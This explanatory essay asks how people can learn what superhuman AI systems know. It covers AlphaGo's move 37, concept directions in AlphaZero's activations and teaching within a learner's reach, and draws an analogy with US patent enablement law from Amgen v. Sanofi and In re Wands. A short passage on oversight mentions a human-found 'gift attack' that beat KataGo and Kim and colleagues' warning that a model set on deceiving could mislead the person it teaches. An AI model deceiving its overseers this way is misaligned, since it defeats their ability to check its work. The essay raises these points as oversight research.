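# Extracting teachable knowledge from AI systems that outperform their overseers

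## What it means to learn from a system better than its overseers

Some AI systems do a task better than their overseers, the people responsible for judging their work. Overseers may find out that an answer is right without learning what led the system to it. Researchers who study how to extract teachable knowledge try to turn a system's knowledge into explanations that people can check, understand and use on new problems. They have tried this with programs that play chess and Go, with networks trained on mathematical and biological data, and with language models. Patent law has dealt with a related problem for much longer by requiring inventors to disclose enough for other skilled people to make and use their inventions.

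### Move 37

Much of the discussion starts from one move in Go, a board game in which two players place black and white stones to surround territory. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world championships. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing one, and Go players learn from an early age to play it only on the third or fourth line. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), DeepMind's David Silver recalls that players suspected the operator of a mistake. In DeepMind's London office, Marc Lanctot, who had helped build AlphaGo, spent the next hour or two with colleagues guessing at its plan. On the live broadcast, the professional player Michael Redmond put the stone on his demonstration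 board and then moved it somewhere else, as one participant points out in *What was so great about Move 37*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

Evidence that the move was good came slowly. According to the American Go E-Journal, AlphaGo's estimates had begun to favour it by midway through the game, but the professional commentators still could not tell who was ahead. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that a hundred or so moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. People supplied the explanations. On the day of the game, Kierulf (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo Don't Care* that the shoulder hit made AlphaGo's odd-looking stones at moves 15 and 29 work. Redmond later spent months on video commentaries about games that AlphaGo had played against itself. He told Nextgov, in *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017),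 that one of the hardest parts was to "attach stories" to the moves.

Move 37 was probably less decisive than it is commonly said to be. David Wu, the main developer of the later and stronger Go program KataGo, wrote in the LessWrong discussion that modern programs' evaluation of the position hardly changes around move 37, that AlphaGo had other options about equally good, and that Lee's reply was fine. That doesn't make it a bad move, since KataGo's analysis in AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) has Black play the same shoulder hit after making one other exchange.

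### Verification, reuse and understanding

People can gain three distinct things from a system that outperforms them. Verification establishes that a result is correct, whether or not anyone knows why. Reuse means applying what the system disclosed to new cases without asking it again. Understanding means grasping why a result holds, well enough to extend it or predict when it will fail.

In *The value of conceptual knowledge*, the economists Davies and Sankar (2026) describe a farmer who knows that fertilizers help crops grow but not why. Suppose this farmer also has a program that recommends fertilizers. The farmer can spread the recommended product on one strip of a field, leave the next strip bare and weigh both harvests. This verifies the recommendation for that field only. Alternatively, the program might supply a rule, such as one product for sandy soil and another for clay. The farmer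 can reuse the rule on new fields without testing it or understanding why soil type matters. Or the farmer might learn that fertilizers work by supplying nitrogen, and so expect them to do little where the soil already has plenty. A farmer who understands this but has run no trial and cannot measure soil nitrogen still has no verified recommendation and no way to choose a product for the next field.

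Verification, understanding and reuse were also separate in Go. KataGo, a stronger player, agrees with move 37, which verifies the move to some extent but doesn't explain it. After the match, professionals began to copy AlphaGo's early invasion of the corner at the three-three point. Nextgov reported that no one fully understood how some of these new tactics led to victory, and that the experiments had not yet brought consistent wins. These players were reusing the move with little understanding of it, and the only verification they had was indirect, in that a very strong program had chosen it.

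### What machines know and people do not

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) uses M for what a machine knows and H for what humans know, including the abilities that knowledge makes possible. M∩H is what both know, H−M is what only humans know, and M−H is what only the machine knows. An overseer would have to learn what is in M−H, and Schut and colleagues give move 37 as a prominent example.

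Two numbers give a rough sense of the gap. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo beat in 2015, says in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* that AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose the move. According to Wu, a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search through possible continuations. The comparison is only suggestive, because the figures come from different programs and measure different things (how likely a person is to play the move, and how strongly a network trained on self-play favors it).

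The sets also change as people learn. Silver remarks in Dharna and colleagues that Go players now consider the fifth-line shoulder hit reasonable, so it now belongs to M∩H. H also depends on whose knowledge one counts, since a grandmaster knows plenty that would be new to a club player.

Schut and colleagues name three reasons a machine can outperform people: greater computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have. Computing power alone offers a learner very little. In a 2023 preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, they note that early chess engines relied on human chess knowledge and owed their strength to considering orders of magnitude more variations than any person could. Such an engine chooses a move by comparing a vast number of continuations, which nobody can do during a game, and the comparison doesn't provide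 a shorter explanation that a person could apply to the next position. A new way of reasoning or a missing piece of knowledge may be compact enough to teach. Schut and colleagues therefore use the term superhuman knowledge for these two and exclude raw computation.

The distinction is less clear in real cases, since a long search can turn up a pattern that people then learn as a rule. Move 37 seems to fall on the teachable side. Wu argues that the continuations are not complicated and that the difficulty lies in judging whether the resulting positions will be good 50 to 100 moves later, which he expects no player or program could settle by brute force. He also doubts that anyone can usefully put this judgement into words, and he thinks the professionals who share it today mostly got it by practising with the programs. If he is right, people can learn some machine-only knowledge that cannot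 usefully be put into words, and a demand for verbal explanations would miss it.

### Activations and concept directions

Practicing with a program's moves treats the program as a closed box, but researchers can also study the calculations inside it. A neural network, the kind of program at the core of AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, is a calculation arranged in layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training, adds them up, applies a simple adjustment (such as turning negative totals into zero) and passes the result on. The numbers the units produce for a given input are the network's activations. One late layer of AlphaZero produces 16,384 activations for each chess position. Researchers can treat these as the coordinates of a point in a space with 16,384 dimensions, so that each position has its own point.

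Many researchers assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. A concept vector v is then a list of numbers as long as the list of activations z, and the sum

v · z = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + v₃z₃ + …

measures how strongly the concept is present: the further the point lies in the direction v, the higher the score. To find the direction for a familiar concept, a researcher collects positions that show it and positions that do not, looks for a v that scores the first group higher, and then tries that v on fresh positions. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, recovered many human chess concepts from the network's activations in roughly this way, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. So M∩H is large even for a program that taught itself. For M−H the recipe breaks down at its first step, because nobody can label examples of a concept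 that nobody has. Schut and colleagues had to search for directions without labels before they could teach anything to their four grandmasters.

Schut and colleagues concede that the assumption of straight directions is a strong one, and it fails in some simple cases. Suppose two units each output 0 or 1, and a concept is present when exactly one of them outputs 1. The concept is then present in the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not in (0, 0) and (1, 1). For any direction v, the scores of the first pair add up to v₁ + v₂, and so do the scores of the second pair. The first two therefore cannot both score higher than the other two, so no direction captures the concept. A search for directions would miss it, with no indication that it had.

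Other problems arise even when a direction exists. The preprint by Schut and colleagues reviews work in which different sets of examples for the same concept led to inconsistent conclusions, and work that questions whether a fitted vector matches what people mean by the concept's name. It also treats the causal link between a concept and a network's output as an open research problem. A researcher may be able to read a concept from the activations even though the network's output depends on something else. A program like AlphaZero also combines the network with a search through possible continuations, so the network's activations for a single position contain only part of the information the program uses to choose a move.

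### What a learner can reach

Finding knowledge that only a machine has does not guarantee that people can learn it. Several researchers use the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development to describe which knowledge people can learn. The zone covers tasks that a learner cannot yet do alone but can do with guidance from an adult or a more capable peer. It excludes tasks the learner can already do alone and tasks that are too hard even with guidance.

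The zone differs from learner to learner. Schut and colleagues chose some of the world's strongest chess players partly because AlphaZero's concepts might lie within the zone for them, even if not for others. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose adapting the teaching to the learner as well, though they did not test the idea experimentally. In their example, a language model works out from conversation what a chess player already understands (sacrifices, say, but not complex positional play) and then sets puzzles just beyond that point.

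Redmond's description of AlphaGo's games against itself suggests what knowledge above the zone looks like. He told Nextgov that players faced with some of the openings "just sort of give up". But the zone is hard to use for prediction, because one learns where it ends by trying to teach someone and testing the result, and failure may mean only that the teaching was poor. The classroom analogy is also loose, since Vygotsky's guide can usually talk about the task as well as do it, while AlphaGo offered no guidance beyond its moves and its estimates of who was winning.

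### Why overseers want this, and the case for checking outcomes

A person who has learned what a system knows can judge its work directly. Anyone else has to trust the system or find an indirect check. Redmond's correction of move 37 shows why. If someone with his knowledge had held a veto over AlphaGo's moves, that person might well have rejected a good one. According to an essay published by the Future of Life Institute, people who believe they have spotted a mistake by AlphaGo should doubt themselves first, much as they should doubt that they can spot an exploitable pattern in share prices by eye.

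Deferring to the stronger system is a sensible bet on any single move but a worrying policy for oversight, because an overseer who always defers will never catch a real error, and strong systems do make them. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes how the Go expert Kellin Pelrine learned a strategy called the gift attack and used it to beat KataGo. The weakness had not shown in KataGo's excellent record against ordinary opponents. Kim and colleagues worry that, in the longer term, people's understanding will fall further behind as the systems improve. They also caution that, under their own remedy, a model that sets out to deceive may mislead the person it is teaching, so for high-stakes safety work they would rather inspect the model's internals.

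The opposing view holds that overseers can skip the explanation and check the outcome. A game of Go ends with a winner. A harvest can go on the scales. A proof-checking program accepts or rejects a formal proof whether or not any mathematician can follow it. Where a test is cheap and covers the cases that matter, this view seems right, and the model in Davies and Sankar makes the point precise. Two fertilizers have unknown effects, each with prior variance σ² (a measure of the farmer's uncertainty), and because both supply nitrogen the effects have correlation ρ. The farmer can afford one trial, whose result carries noise with variance σᵤ². A farmer who knows about nitrogen tries both products together in equal amounts, and the average uncertainty falls by

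(1 + ρ)²σ⁴ / 2[(1 + ρ)σ² + σᵤ²].

A farmer who treats the two effects as unrelated gets a reduction of only σ⁴ / 2(σ² + σᵤ²). With both variances set to 1 and ρ at 0.8, that reduction is about 0.25, compared with about 0.58 for a farmer who knows the concept, so the concept more than doubles what a farmer learns from one trial. This advantage approaches zero as the number of trials grows without limit, so in this model knowing the concept doesn't improve decisions for someone who can test everything as often as needed.

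Most overseers are not in that position. The value of AlphaGo's stone became clear only after about a hundred moves, and a medical treatment or an engineering design may take years to evaluate, or allow only one attempt. Concepts also seem to help in practice when data are scarce. Davies and Sankar report that in a related field experiment in Uganda, farmers who received concepts along with data made more profitable decisions than farmers who received only the data.

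Sceptics of explanation are still right that an explanation can satisfy people without teaching them anything. Wu worries that a verbal account of move 37 would merely stop curiosity. To check whether people have learned, a teacher can test them before and after the teaching on problems nobody has taught them, and see whether they do better. This transfer test is also an outcome check, applied to the learner instead of the machine.

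## Amgen v. Sanofi: how much a patent must teach

A transfer test can show that learners gained something from an explanation, but not how much the explanation should have taught them. Patent law has a standard for that. An inventor gets the right to stop others from making or using an invention for a limited time, usually 20 years from filing. In exchange, the inventor publishes instructions that let others make and use it once that right expires. Judge Pauline Newman of the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court that hears patent cases, wrote in a separate opinion in *In re Wands* (1988) that the system rewards an inventor for "having taught the world something it didn't know". Inventors would like the broadest right for the least teaching, so courts have to decide how much teaching a patent requires.

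A patent's specification describes the invention. Its claims, the numbered sentences at the end, define what others may not do without permission. Under section 112(a) of title 35 of the United States Code, the specification must describe how to make and use the invention "in such full, clear, concise, and exact terms" that any person skilled in the art can do both. Lawyers call this requirement enablement. The person skilled in the art is a hypothetical reader with ordinary skill in the field, so the inventor need not repeat what such a reader already knows. The statute has no rule about experiments, but judges have decided that the reader may have to do some, provided the amount is not "undue". They have also decided that the specification must enable the full scope of the claims, meaning everything they cover.

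### Antibodies defined by what they do

The Supreme Court's main modern decision on enablement, *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), concerned drugs that lower LDL cholesterol, the kind associated with heart disease. Receptors remove LDL from the bloodstream, but a natural protein called PCSK9 binds to those receptors and degrades them. An antibody is a protein that attaches to a specific target, and one that attaches to PCSK9 in the right place keeps it off the receptors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), Amgen developed one such antibody, sold as Repatha, and its competitor Sanofi developed another, sold as Praluent. In 2011 each company patented its own antibody by its amino acid sequence, the order of the protein's building blocks.

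Amgen also obtained two patents on a much larger class. Claim 1 of one of them, as Docket Alarm (2021) reproduces it, covers any isolated monoclonal antibody that binds to at least one of 15 listed amino acids on PCSK9 and blocks PCSK9 from binding to the receptor. A monoclonal antibody is a single pure antibody produced by a line of identical cells. The claim describes the target in detail but does not specify what the antibody is made of, so it covers any monoclonal antibody with these two functions, including Praluent.

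The specification gave the sequences of 26 antibodies that bind to the right region of PCSK9 and block it, and the three-dimensional structures of two of them. Evidence in the case indicated that the claims covered millions of antibodies. Amgen offered two methods for finding the rest. In the "roadmap", scientists generate a range of candidate antibodies, then test which ones bind to that region and block PCSK9. In "conservative substitution", they start with an antibody known to work, replace selected amino acids with similar ones, and test whether the altered antibody still works.

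Amgen sued Sanofi for infringement. A jury sided with Amgen, but the trial judge held the broad claims invalid because the specification did not enable them, and in 2021 the Federal Circuit agreed. The parties disputed how many antibodies the claims covered, but the Fed Circuit Blog (2021) reports that the appeals court focused on how much more functionally diverse the claimed antibodies were than Amgen's examples. In May 2023 the Supreme Court affirmed unanimously.

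### Why two working methods were not enough

According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court did not dispute that Amgen's two methods could in theory produce every antibody in the class. Sanofi won because both methods end in a test, and antibody science is too unpredictable for a researcher to know the result in advance. A researcher who swaps one amino acid for another, for example, must test the antibody to learn whether it still blocks PCSK9. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the opinion, therefore called the methods "little more than two research assignments". Savas, Thomas and Trybus (2023), in *Amgen Inc. et al. v. Sanofi, et al*, quote a harsher phrase from the opinion, "a hunting license".

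The opinion, as JD Supra recounts it, compares the problem to a combination lock with 100 tumblers, each with 20 positions. (The 20 fits because proteins are built mostly from 20 kinds of amino acid.) An inventor finds some combinations that open the lock, claims every combination that opens it, and tells everyone else to try combinations at random and write down the ones that work. The lock has 20¹⁰⁰ settings, about 1.3 × 10¹³⁰, so this advice is of little use.

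Conservative substitution starts from a combination that works, but this helps less than one might expect. Changing one tumbler gives 100 × 19 = 1,900 new settings, and changing any two gives 4,950 × 19², or about 1.8 million. Allowing only similar amino acids shrinks these numbers a good deal, but somebody still has to test the settings that remain.

Amgen objected that the Federal Circuit had punished it for the size of its discovery by counting the time a person would need to make every antibody in the class. Under that test, the more fundamental a discovery was, the harder it would be to patent. The Supreme Court answered that cumulative effort was neither the test nor the reason Amgen lost. That seems logically right, because a reader may be able to produce any member of an enormous class directly, just as someone who knows how to write even numbers doesn't need a list of them. Amgen's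 readers could verify whether an antibody they had made worked, but the 26 examples gave them little help in predicting whether a quite different one would.

Critics of the decision have a better argument about incentives. As the Congressional Research Service summarizes it, an inventor who discovers that a whole class of antibodies can treat a disease has contributed more than 26 molecules, and competitors can now copy the idea by using a twenty-seventh. Supporters reply that a patent should cover what an inventor did, not what someone else could do. Gorsuch left it to Congress to balance these concerns. The dispute matters more to drug companies than to the question of how much a disclosure teaches, because one can think Amgen deserved a larger reward and still agree that readers could not learn from its specification which other antibodies would work.

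### Telegraphs, lamps, glue and bricks

Gorsuch presented the ruling as an application of old law, and the older cases explain better than *Amgen* does what would have been enough.

In *O'Reilly v. Morse* (1854), Samuel Morse defended his patents on the telegraph. The Court upheld most of his claims, as BenefitsPRO (2023) recounts, but rejected one as "too broad, and not warranted by law". That claim covered any use of electric current to print characters at a distance, whatever the machinery, though Morse had described only some ways of doing this. The Court worried that a later inventor might find a simpler or cheaper way that used nothing from Morse's specification, but still need his permission to use it.

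*The Incandescent Lamp Patent* (1895) is closer to Amgen's situation. William Sawyer and Albon Man had made a lamp with a conductor of carbonized paper. They guessed that it worked because paper is fibrous, and they claimed all carbonized fibrous or textile material. The company that held their patent sued over lamps of Thomas Edison's design, which used bamboo. Most fibrous materials did not work. The 1895 opinion describes how Edison tried thirty or forty kinds of wood and gave them up, then got surprisingly good results from a strip of bamboo off the edge of a palm-leaf fan. Sawyer and Man's patent would not have spared him this search.

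The guess was wrong. According to the opinion, bamboo seemed suitable because its fibers run more nearly parallel than those of other woods. Being fibrous was, if anything, a disadvantage in itself. The Court said that an inventor who had found a quality common to fibrous and textile materials that made them peculiarly suited to electric lighting might have deserved a claim to the whole class.

In *Amgen*, the Court repeated this rule for modern patents. A specification need not describe every member of a class. A few examples may be enough if the inventor also discloses "some general quality" that all the members share and that makes them especially suited to the job. The Court took this idea from the lamp case. According to the US Patent and Trademark Office's *Guidelines for Assessing Enablement in Utility Applications and Patents* (2024), written for its examiners, the Court added that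 disclosing such a quality may reliably enable a skilled person to make and use everything claimed, "not merely a subset". The law firm Goodwin (2023) notes that the Court did not rule out methods like the roadmap for other claims. Such methods might be enough if the inventor has identified what the successful candidates have in common.

*Holland Furniture v. Perkins Glue* (1928) shows why it would not have helped Amgen to argue that its antibodies share a quality because they all bind to the same region of PCSK9 and block it. The Perkins company had developed a starch glue about as good as animal glue for attaching wood veneer, and claimed all starch glues with substantially the same properties as animal glue. Those glues did share a property, but it was only the desired result. As Savas and colleagues describe it, the specification told glue makers to choose a starch that would give a product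 as good as animal glue when they combined it with three parts of water and alkali. A glue maker who did not already know which starches would work had to make the glue to find out.

So a general quality has to be something a reader can recognize in a candidate before testing it. The Court does not put it in quite these words, but the lamp and glue cases make little sense otherwise. A person can check under a microscope whether a material's fibers run parallel, but has to test the material to learn whether it makes a good filament.

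A patent may still leave the reader some adjustments to make. In *Wood v. Underhill* (1846), the inventor had patented a way of making bricks by mixing coal dust into the clay. He gave a general proportion of dust to clay, but said some clays would need a little more and others less. The Court held that this could be enough, since no single proportion would suit every clay. In *Minerals Separation v. Hyde* (1916), users of a patented process for separating metal from ore with small amounts of oil had to run preliminary tests on each ore, and the Court accepted that too. A brickmaker with an unfamiliar clay starts near the right proportion and adjusts only that, whereas someone using Amgen's roadmap to find a new antibody has no comparable starting point or direction.

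### Measuring trial and error: In re Wands

The Supreme Court did not give a test in *Amgen* for how much experimenting is too much, beyond saying that what is reasonable depends on the invention and its field. Lower courts and examiners use eight factors from *In re Wands*, another antibody case, which the inventors won.

Jack Wands and two colleagues invented a test for hepatitis B using antibodies of a class called IgM that bind very tightly to a protein on the surface of the virus. To make them, a scientist injects a mouse with the protein, takes antibody-producing cells from its spleen, and fuses them with tumor cells. Each hybrid cell can multiply indefinitely and produces one kind of antibody. The scientist then screens the hybrids for those that produce IgM antibodies that bind tightly enough. The patent office rejected the claims because it considered this way of finding suitable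 antibodies too unreliable. The Federal Circuit reversed. The table applies the court's eight factors to the facts.

| Factor | Facts in *Wands* |
|---|---|
| Quantity of experimentation | The inventors went through the whole procedure three times and got a suitable antibody each time |
| Direction or guidance | An earlier patent, which the application incorporated, gave detailed steps for immunizing the mice and producing the hybrids |
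| Working examples | Four antibodies met every requirement, and the public could obtain one suitable cell line from a depository |
| Nature of the invention | Screening many cells to find a good one is normal in this kind of work |
| State of the prior art | Methods for making and screening such antibodies were well known by 1980 |
| Skill of people in the field | High |
| Predictability | The first four cell fusions failed, and the next six all produced antibodies against the virus protein |
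| Breadth of the claims | Tests using any IgM antibody that binds the protein above a set strength, and such antibodies in labeled or attached form |

The argument was mostly about predictability, and it depended on which hybrids to count when calculating the success rate. The inventors had 143 hybrids whose antibodies bound strongly in a first screen. They analyzed nine of them further and found four that met all the requirements. Three of the other five belonged to the wrong class, and nobody had measured the binding strength of the last two precisely. The inventors froze the remaining 134. The patent office divided the four successes by all 143 hybrids and got a success rate of 2.8%, while the inventors divided by the nine they had analyzed further and got 44%.

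The judges thought the office's figure absurd, because every untested cell an inventor saved would make the results look less predictable. The arithmetic partly supports them. If only four of the 143 hybrids had been suitable, the chance of finding all four among nine picked at random would be about 1 in 130,000. But nine is a small sample, so four successes are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate anywhere from about 14% to 79%. The office also pointed out that nobody had established that the nine were chosen at random.

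The difference may not have mattered much. When a fraction *p* of candidates works, a person has to test 1/*p* of them on average to find one. That makes two or three tests at the inventors' rate, seven at 14%, and about 36 at the office's rate of 2.8%, in a field where scientists often screened hundreds of cells at a time. The judges said in a footnote that even 2.8% would not have required them to find the experimentation undue, because no numerical cutoff is decisive by itself.

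Newman agreed that the inventors did not have to deposit more cell lines, but dissented on the breadth of the claims. The inventors claimed the entire class of high-affinity IgM antibodies for these tests, and Newman thought four examples were too few to support a claim that broad. The inventors had tested whether a skilled person could find a suitable antibody, but not whether the whole class behaved as they said.

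*Amgen* seems closer to Newman's dissent in *Wands* than to the majority. Amgen's roadmap is also a recipe for making and screening antibodies, and a skilled person who followed it would presumably find some that worked. The Federal Circuit has said that the two decisions are consistent, because Amgen's claims covered much more functional diversity than its examples, the field was unpredictable over that range, and the specification gave too little guidance. This explanation has some merit. The inventors in *Wands* had also maintained that all IgM antibodies to the virus protein bind tightly, which, if true, is a general quality that narrows the search before any screening. Still, *Wands* relied mostly on getting one success, while *Amgen* requires a patent to enable the entire class, and it isn't obvious that the judges of 2023 would have decided *Wands* the same way.

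### How courts and examiners have applied Amgen

The Federal Circuit applied *Amgen* within months, in *Baxalta v. Genentech* (September 2023). According to Shearman's *Federal Circuit Finds Antibody Claims Invalid For Lack Of Enablement*, the patent covered every antibody that binds to a blood-clotting protein called Factor IX (or its active form, IXa) and increases the clotting activity of Factor IXa. The specification disclosed 11 such antibodies and a way to produce and screen more, but the claims potentially covered millions. The court found no material difference from *Amgen*, because the patent left readers to repeat the trial and error that the inventors had gone through to find their 11. The court also held that *Amgen*'s "unreasonable" experimentation means the same as the older "undue" experimentation, so the *Wands* factors still apply. Akin Gump's *In the Aftermath of Amgen v.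 Sanofi* concludes that applicants should try to identify a general quality that members of the class share.

Courts have extended the reasoning beyond antibodies. *Medytox v. Galderma* (2023) concerned a botulinum toxin treatment with a claimed response rate of 50% or more, which the court read as a range up to 100%. The specification had at most three examples above 50%, and the patent office's appeal board found that a skilled reader could not exceed 62% without undue experimentation, so the inventors had taught roughly the bottom quarter of the range they claimed. *In re Starrett* (2023) involved an application for storing data for telepathic communication, with a claim containing 47 "or" clauses. If each clause offers two options, the claim covers 2⁴⁷ versions, or just over 140 trillion, which matches the figure in the case. The examiner had faulted the specification for never describing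 how the claimed elements function, and the court agreed.

In January 2024 the USPTO told its examiners to keep using the *Wands* factors and to apply *Amgen* in every field of technology. The guidelines do not have the force of law. They are also one-sided, since the inventor won none of the later cases they discuss, as Crowell's *Enabling Practitioners* (2024) notes. *Supreme Court rules invalid Amgen's patent on cholesterol-lowering drug* (Fraser, 2023) had expected most patents on whole classes to become harder to defend, though the Court insisted that it had not raised the standard for them.

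Inventors sometimes win disputes over how much a patent must teach. In *In re Entresto* (2025), the Federal Circuit upheld a Novartis patent on a combination of two heart drugs, valsartan and sacubitril. A generic manufacturer had argued that the patent failed to teach a form in which the two drugs bind together in a complex. Nobody knew of that form when Novartis filed, and the judges held that the specification did not have to enable it. Courts judge enablement by what the inventor claimed and what skilled people could do with the disclosure at the time of filing, so a later discovery does not count against the patent.

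### Four questions for an explanation

The law of enablement suggests four questions to ask of any explanation of what a machine has discovered:

1. For which reader is the explanation sufficient?
2. How much does it claim to cover?
3. How much trial and error does it leave to that reader?
4. Does it state a quality that carries to new cases?

These questions are only an analogy, since no law requires an explanation of a Go move or a language model's answer to meet the standard courts apply to patents. They are useful because people have argued over them for more than two centuries with a lot of money at stake, and many of the easy ways to seem to teach without teaching have already come up.

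Suppose the fertilizer program gives a farmer the best product for each of 26 fields and advises a trial on one strip of any other field. The farmer has 26 good answers and a sound way of checking more, which is roughly what Amgen's readers had. Now suppose the program instead supplies the rule about sandy and clay soils. The rule is shorter than the list and covers more fields, because the farmer can recognize soil type before spreading anything. If some clay fields need a slightly larger dose, the farmer has to make a small adjustment, like the brickmaker in *Wood*.

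The intended reader matters because the same rule is useless to somebody who cannot tell sand from clay. Patent law fixes this reader in advance as a person of ordinary skill in the field. Anyone who explains a machine's discovery has to choose a reader too, and a choice made afterwards is suspect because almost any explanation is sufficient for some expert. They also need to state in advance which cases the explanation covers. An explanation that fits the examples used to find it may still be wrong about why they work, just as Sawyer and Man had a working lamp but were wrong about which feature made it work. The natural check is to try the explanation on cases from across its stated range, since cases that resemble the original examples would not have exposed Sawyer and Man's mistake.

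The calculation from *Wands* gives a rough measure of how much trial and error an explanation leaves to the reader. If one candidate in 36 works, and an explanation lets the reader pick out a group in which one in two works, the average search falls from 36 tests to two. If the average stays at 36, the reader has learned nothing about where to look, however convincing the explanation sounds. The measure leaves out how much work each test takes, which may be weeks in biology or a whole game in Go.

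A perfect score on all four questions would not establish understanding, because enablement is mainly about reuse and patent law does not require inventors to know why their inventions work. Someone could learn that parallel fibers make good filaments, and find three more plants that have them, without knowing how the fibers affect the current.

Patent law also allows for knowledge that inventors cannot write down. Under *Wands*, inventors can place living cells in a public depository when words alone may not convey an invention that depends on them. The closest equivalent for an AI system is to give people the program itself, as Go players have with KataGo. But the examiner in *Wands* maintained, and the inventors did not contest, that the one deposited cell line let the public use one antibody and did not enable the claims to the whole class. A program differs in that people can consult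 it about any position, although consulting it is not reuse.

The analogy is weakest when it compares a patent's owner with a researcher. The owner writes the patent, wants broad claims, and may prefer to keep useful details from competitors. A researcher explaining what a network has learned has different incentives, though not necessarily better ones, since a broad finding is easier to publish. A researcher also usually writes no claims, so someone else may have to decide how much the explanation is supposed to cover before anyone can judge whether it falls short.

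Patents also have opponents. Sanofi had a drug to protect and a strong reason to look for antibodies that Amgen's methods would not reliably produce. Both sides brought experts. Savas and colleagues list nine outside briefs for Amgen, 16 for Sanofi and five for neither. The briefs for Sanofi include one from Gregory Winter, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on antibodies. Explanations of AI systems seldom get this scrutiny, so an overseer who asks the four questions about an explanation will often have to answer them alone, perhaps with help from the system that produced it.

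However, the skilled person in patent law is hypothetical. Judges use documents and testimony, usually years after the filing, to decide what such a person could have done. Unlike a teacher who runs a transfer test, they rarely watch anyone try.

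## Patents on things nobody can explain, including AI models

When judges assess what a skilled person could do with a patent, they do not require the inventor to know why the invention works. In the best-known case on this point, *Diamond Rubber v. Consolidated Rubber Tire* (1911), the patent covered a rubber tire for wagons and carriages that sold well because it resisted tilting. The specification did not explain why the tire resisted tilting, and a company accused of infringement argued that this omission made the patent invalid. The Supreme Court disagreed, saying that a patentee may be "baldly empirical, seeing nothing beyond his experiments and result".

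*Patenting the Unexplained* (Seymore, 2019) discusses the rule in modern cases, including *In re Cortright* (1999). An inventor had found that Bag Balm, an ointment for irritated cow udders, could treat baldness in people. The patent office regarded baldness cures as inherently suspect and rejected the application, but the Federal Circuit held that an inventor need not know how or why an invention works. The patent, issued in 2000, specifies how much ointment to rub in and when to expect results. It describes three people who used the ointment and includes only a guess about the cause, involving hormones or infection.

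An inventor can get a patent without knowing why the invention works, or with a wrong theory of why, but the invention must work. In *Newman v. Quigg* (1989), the Federal Circuit repeated that an inventor's theory may be mistaken, but it refused a patent on a machine that supposedly put out more energy than it took in because government tests had shown that it didn't. An inventor who claims a particular cause must also support that claim. The court rejected the Bag Balm inventor's claim to a method of offsetting low hormone levels in the scalp because the application gave only a belief that the ointment did this.

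### Seymore's proposal for explained inventions

Seymore, a professor of both law and chemistry, objects that the rule produces patents from which readers learn little. Suppose an inventor discovers that penicillin cures stomach ulcers and can state the dose and report results from patients, but doesn't know why it works. The patent is valid, but readers find out only how to use the treatment. Anyone who wants to know the cause has to do the experiments, which may infringe the patent in the United States. In *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), the Federal Circuit limited the research exception to purposes such as amusement and idle curiosity, and held that it does not cover work that furthers an institution's legitimate business.

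The example is close to what happened. Doctors first reported treating ulcers successfully with penicillin in 1951. At the time, most scientists believed the stomach was too acidic for bacteria and blamed ulcers on stress or diet. They did not agree until 1994 that the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* was a cause.

Seymore sees no problem with inventions whose workings are easy to see. A paper clip, for example, holds paper because bent wire springs back, and textbooks explain the physics. With chemicals, drugs and industrial processes, neither a drawing nor the product itself reveals the mechanism. For these, Seymore would keep the existing requirement but let inventors also explain how or why the invention works, which he calls mechanistic enablement. Inventors who did so could get broader claims.

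In the ulcer example, the inventor files three claims. The narrowest covers penicillin, the next covers the penams (the chemical family penicillin belongs to), and the broadest covers all beta-lactam antibiotics, which number in the thousands. If the inventor gives no mechanism, only the penicillin claim is likely to survive, because one success gives a skilled reader little reason to expect that other compounds will work. If the inventor also shows that *H. pylori* is responsible and that penicillin kills it by interfering with how it builds its cell wall, Seymore thinks this might justify the whole penam claim and perhaps part of the broadest one. The remaining trial and error would also be easier, since a researcher could test each drug on bacteria in a dish before giving it to a patient.

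A mechanism of this kind serves much the same purpose as the "general quality" that the Supreme Court asked for in *Amgen*, four years after Seymore's article. Inventors who want to claim a whole class therefore already have some reason to look for a mechanism. But some will prefer to get a narrow patent without disclosing the mechanism, because disclosure may teach competitors more than the inventor would like. For example, a reader who knows that a bacterium causes ulcers can try an antibiotic from an unrelated family, which none of the three claims covers.

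The best argument for the existing rule is that it lets inventors file sooner. Since the America Invents Act of 2011, US law has generally given a patent to the first inventor to file, so an inventor who delays filing to work out a mechanism may lose to a rival who doesn't. If the law required an explanation, some inventors would file later and others would keep their methods secret. Patients with ulcers in 1951 would surely have preferred an unexplained recipe to waiting 43 years for an explained one. Seymore accepts this argument, so he makes the explanation optional in his scheme. The drawback is that the scheme offers little to an inventor who is content with a narrow claim.

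### Depositing what words cannot describe

An inventor working with living things may not even be able to write down a recipe. Suppose a bacterium from a soil sample produces a new antibiotic. A reader couldn't build the same strain from a description of its shape and diet, and might never find it in other soil. In *In re Argoudelis* (1970), the inventors had placed such a strain in a public collection and referred to it in their application, and the court accepted the deposit as part of their disclosure. Under the Budapest Treaty of 1977, one deposit in a recognized collection counts for patent purposes in every member country, and the collection must keep the sample for at least 30 years. A reader who obtains the strain can grow it and harvest the antibiotic, even if nobody knows which genes are involved.

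Some people have proposed doing the same for AI models. A trained network may have billions of weights, which nobody could usefully describe in prose, but a depository could store them as a file. A reader with the weights and the code to run them can perform the same calculation as the inventor.

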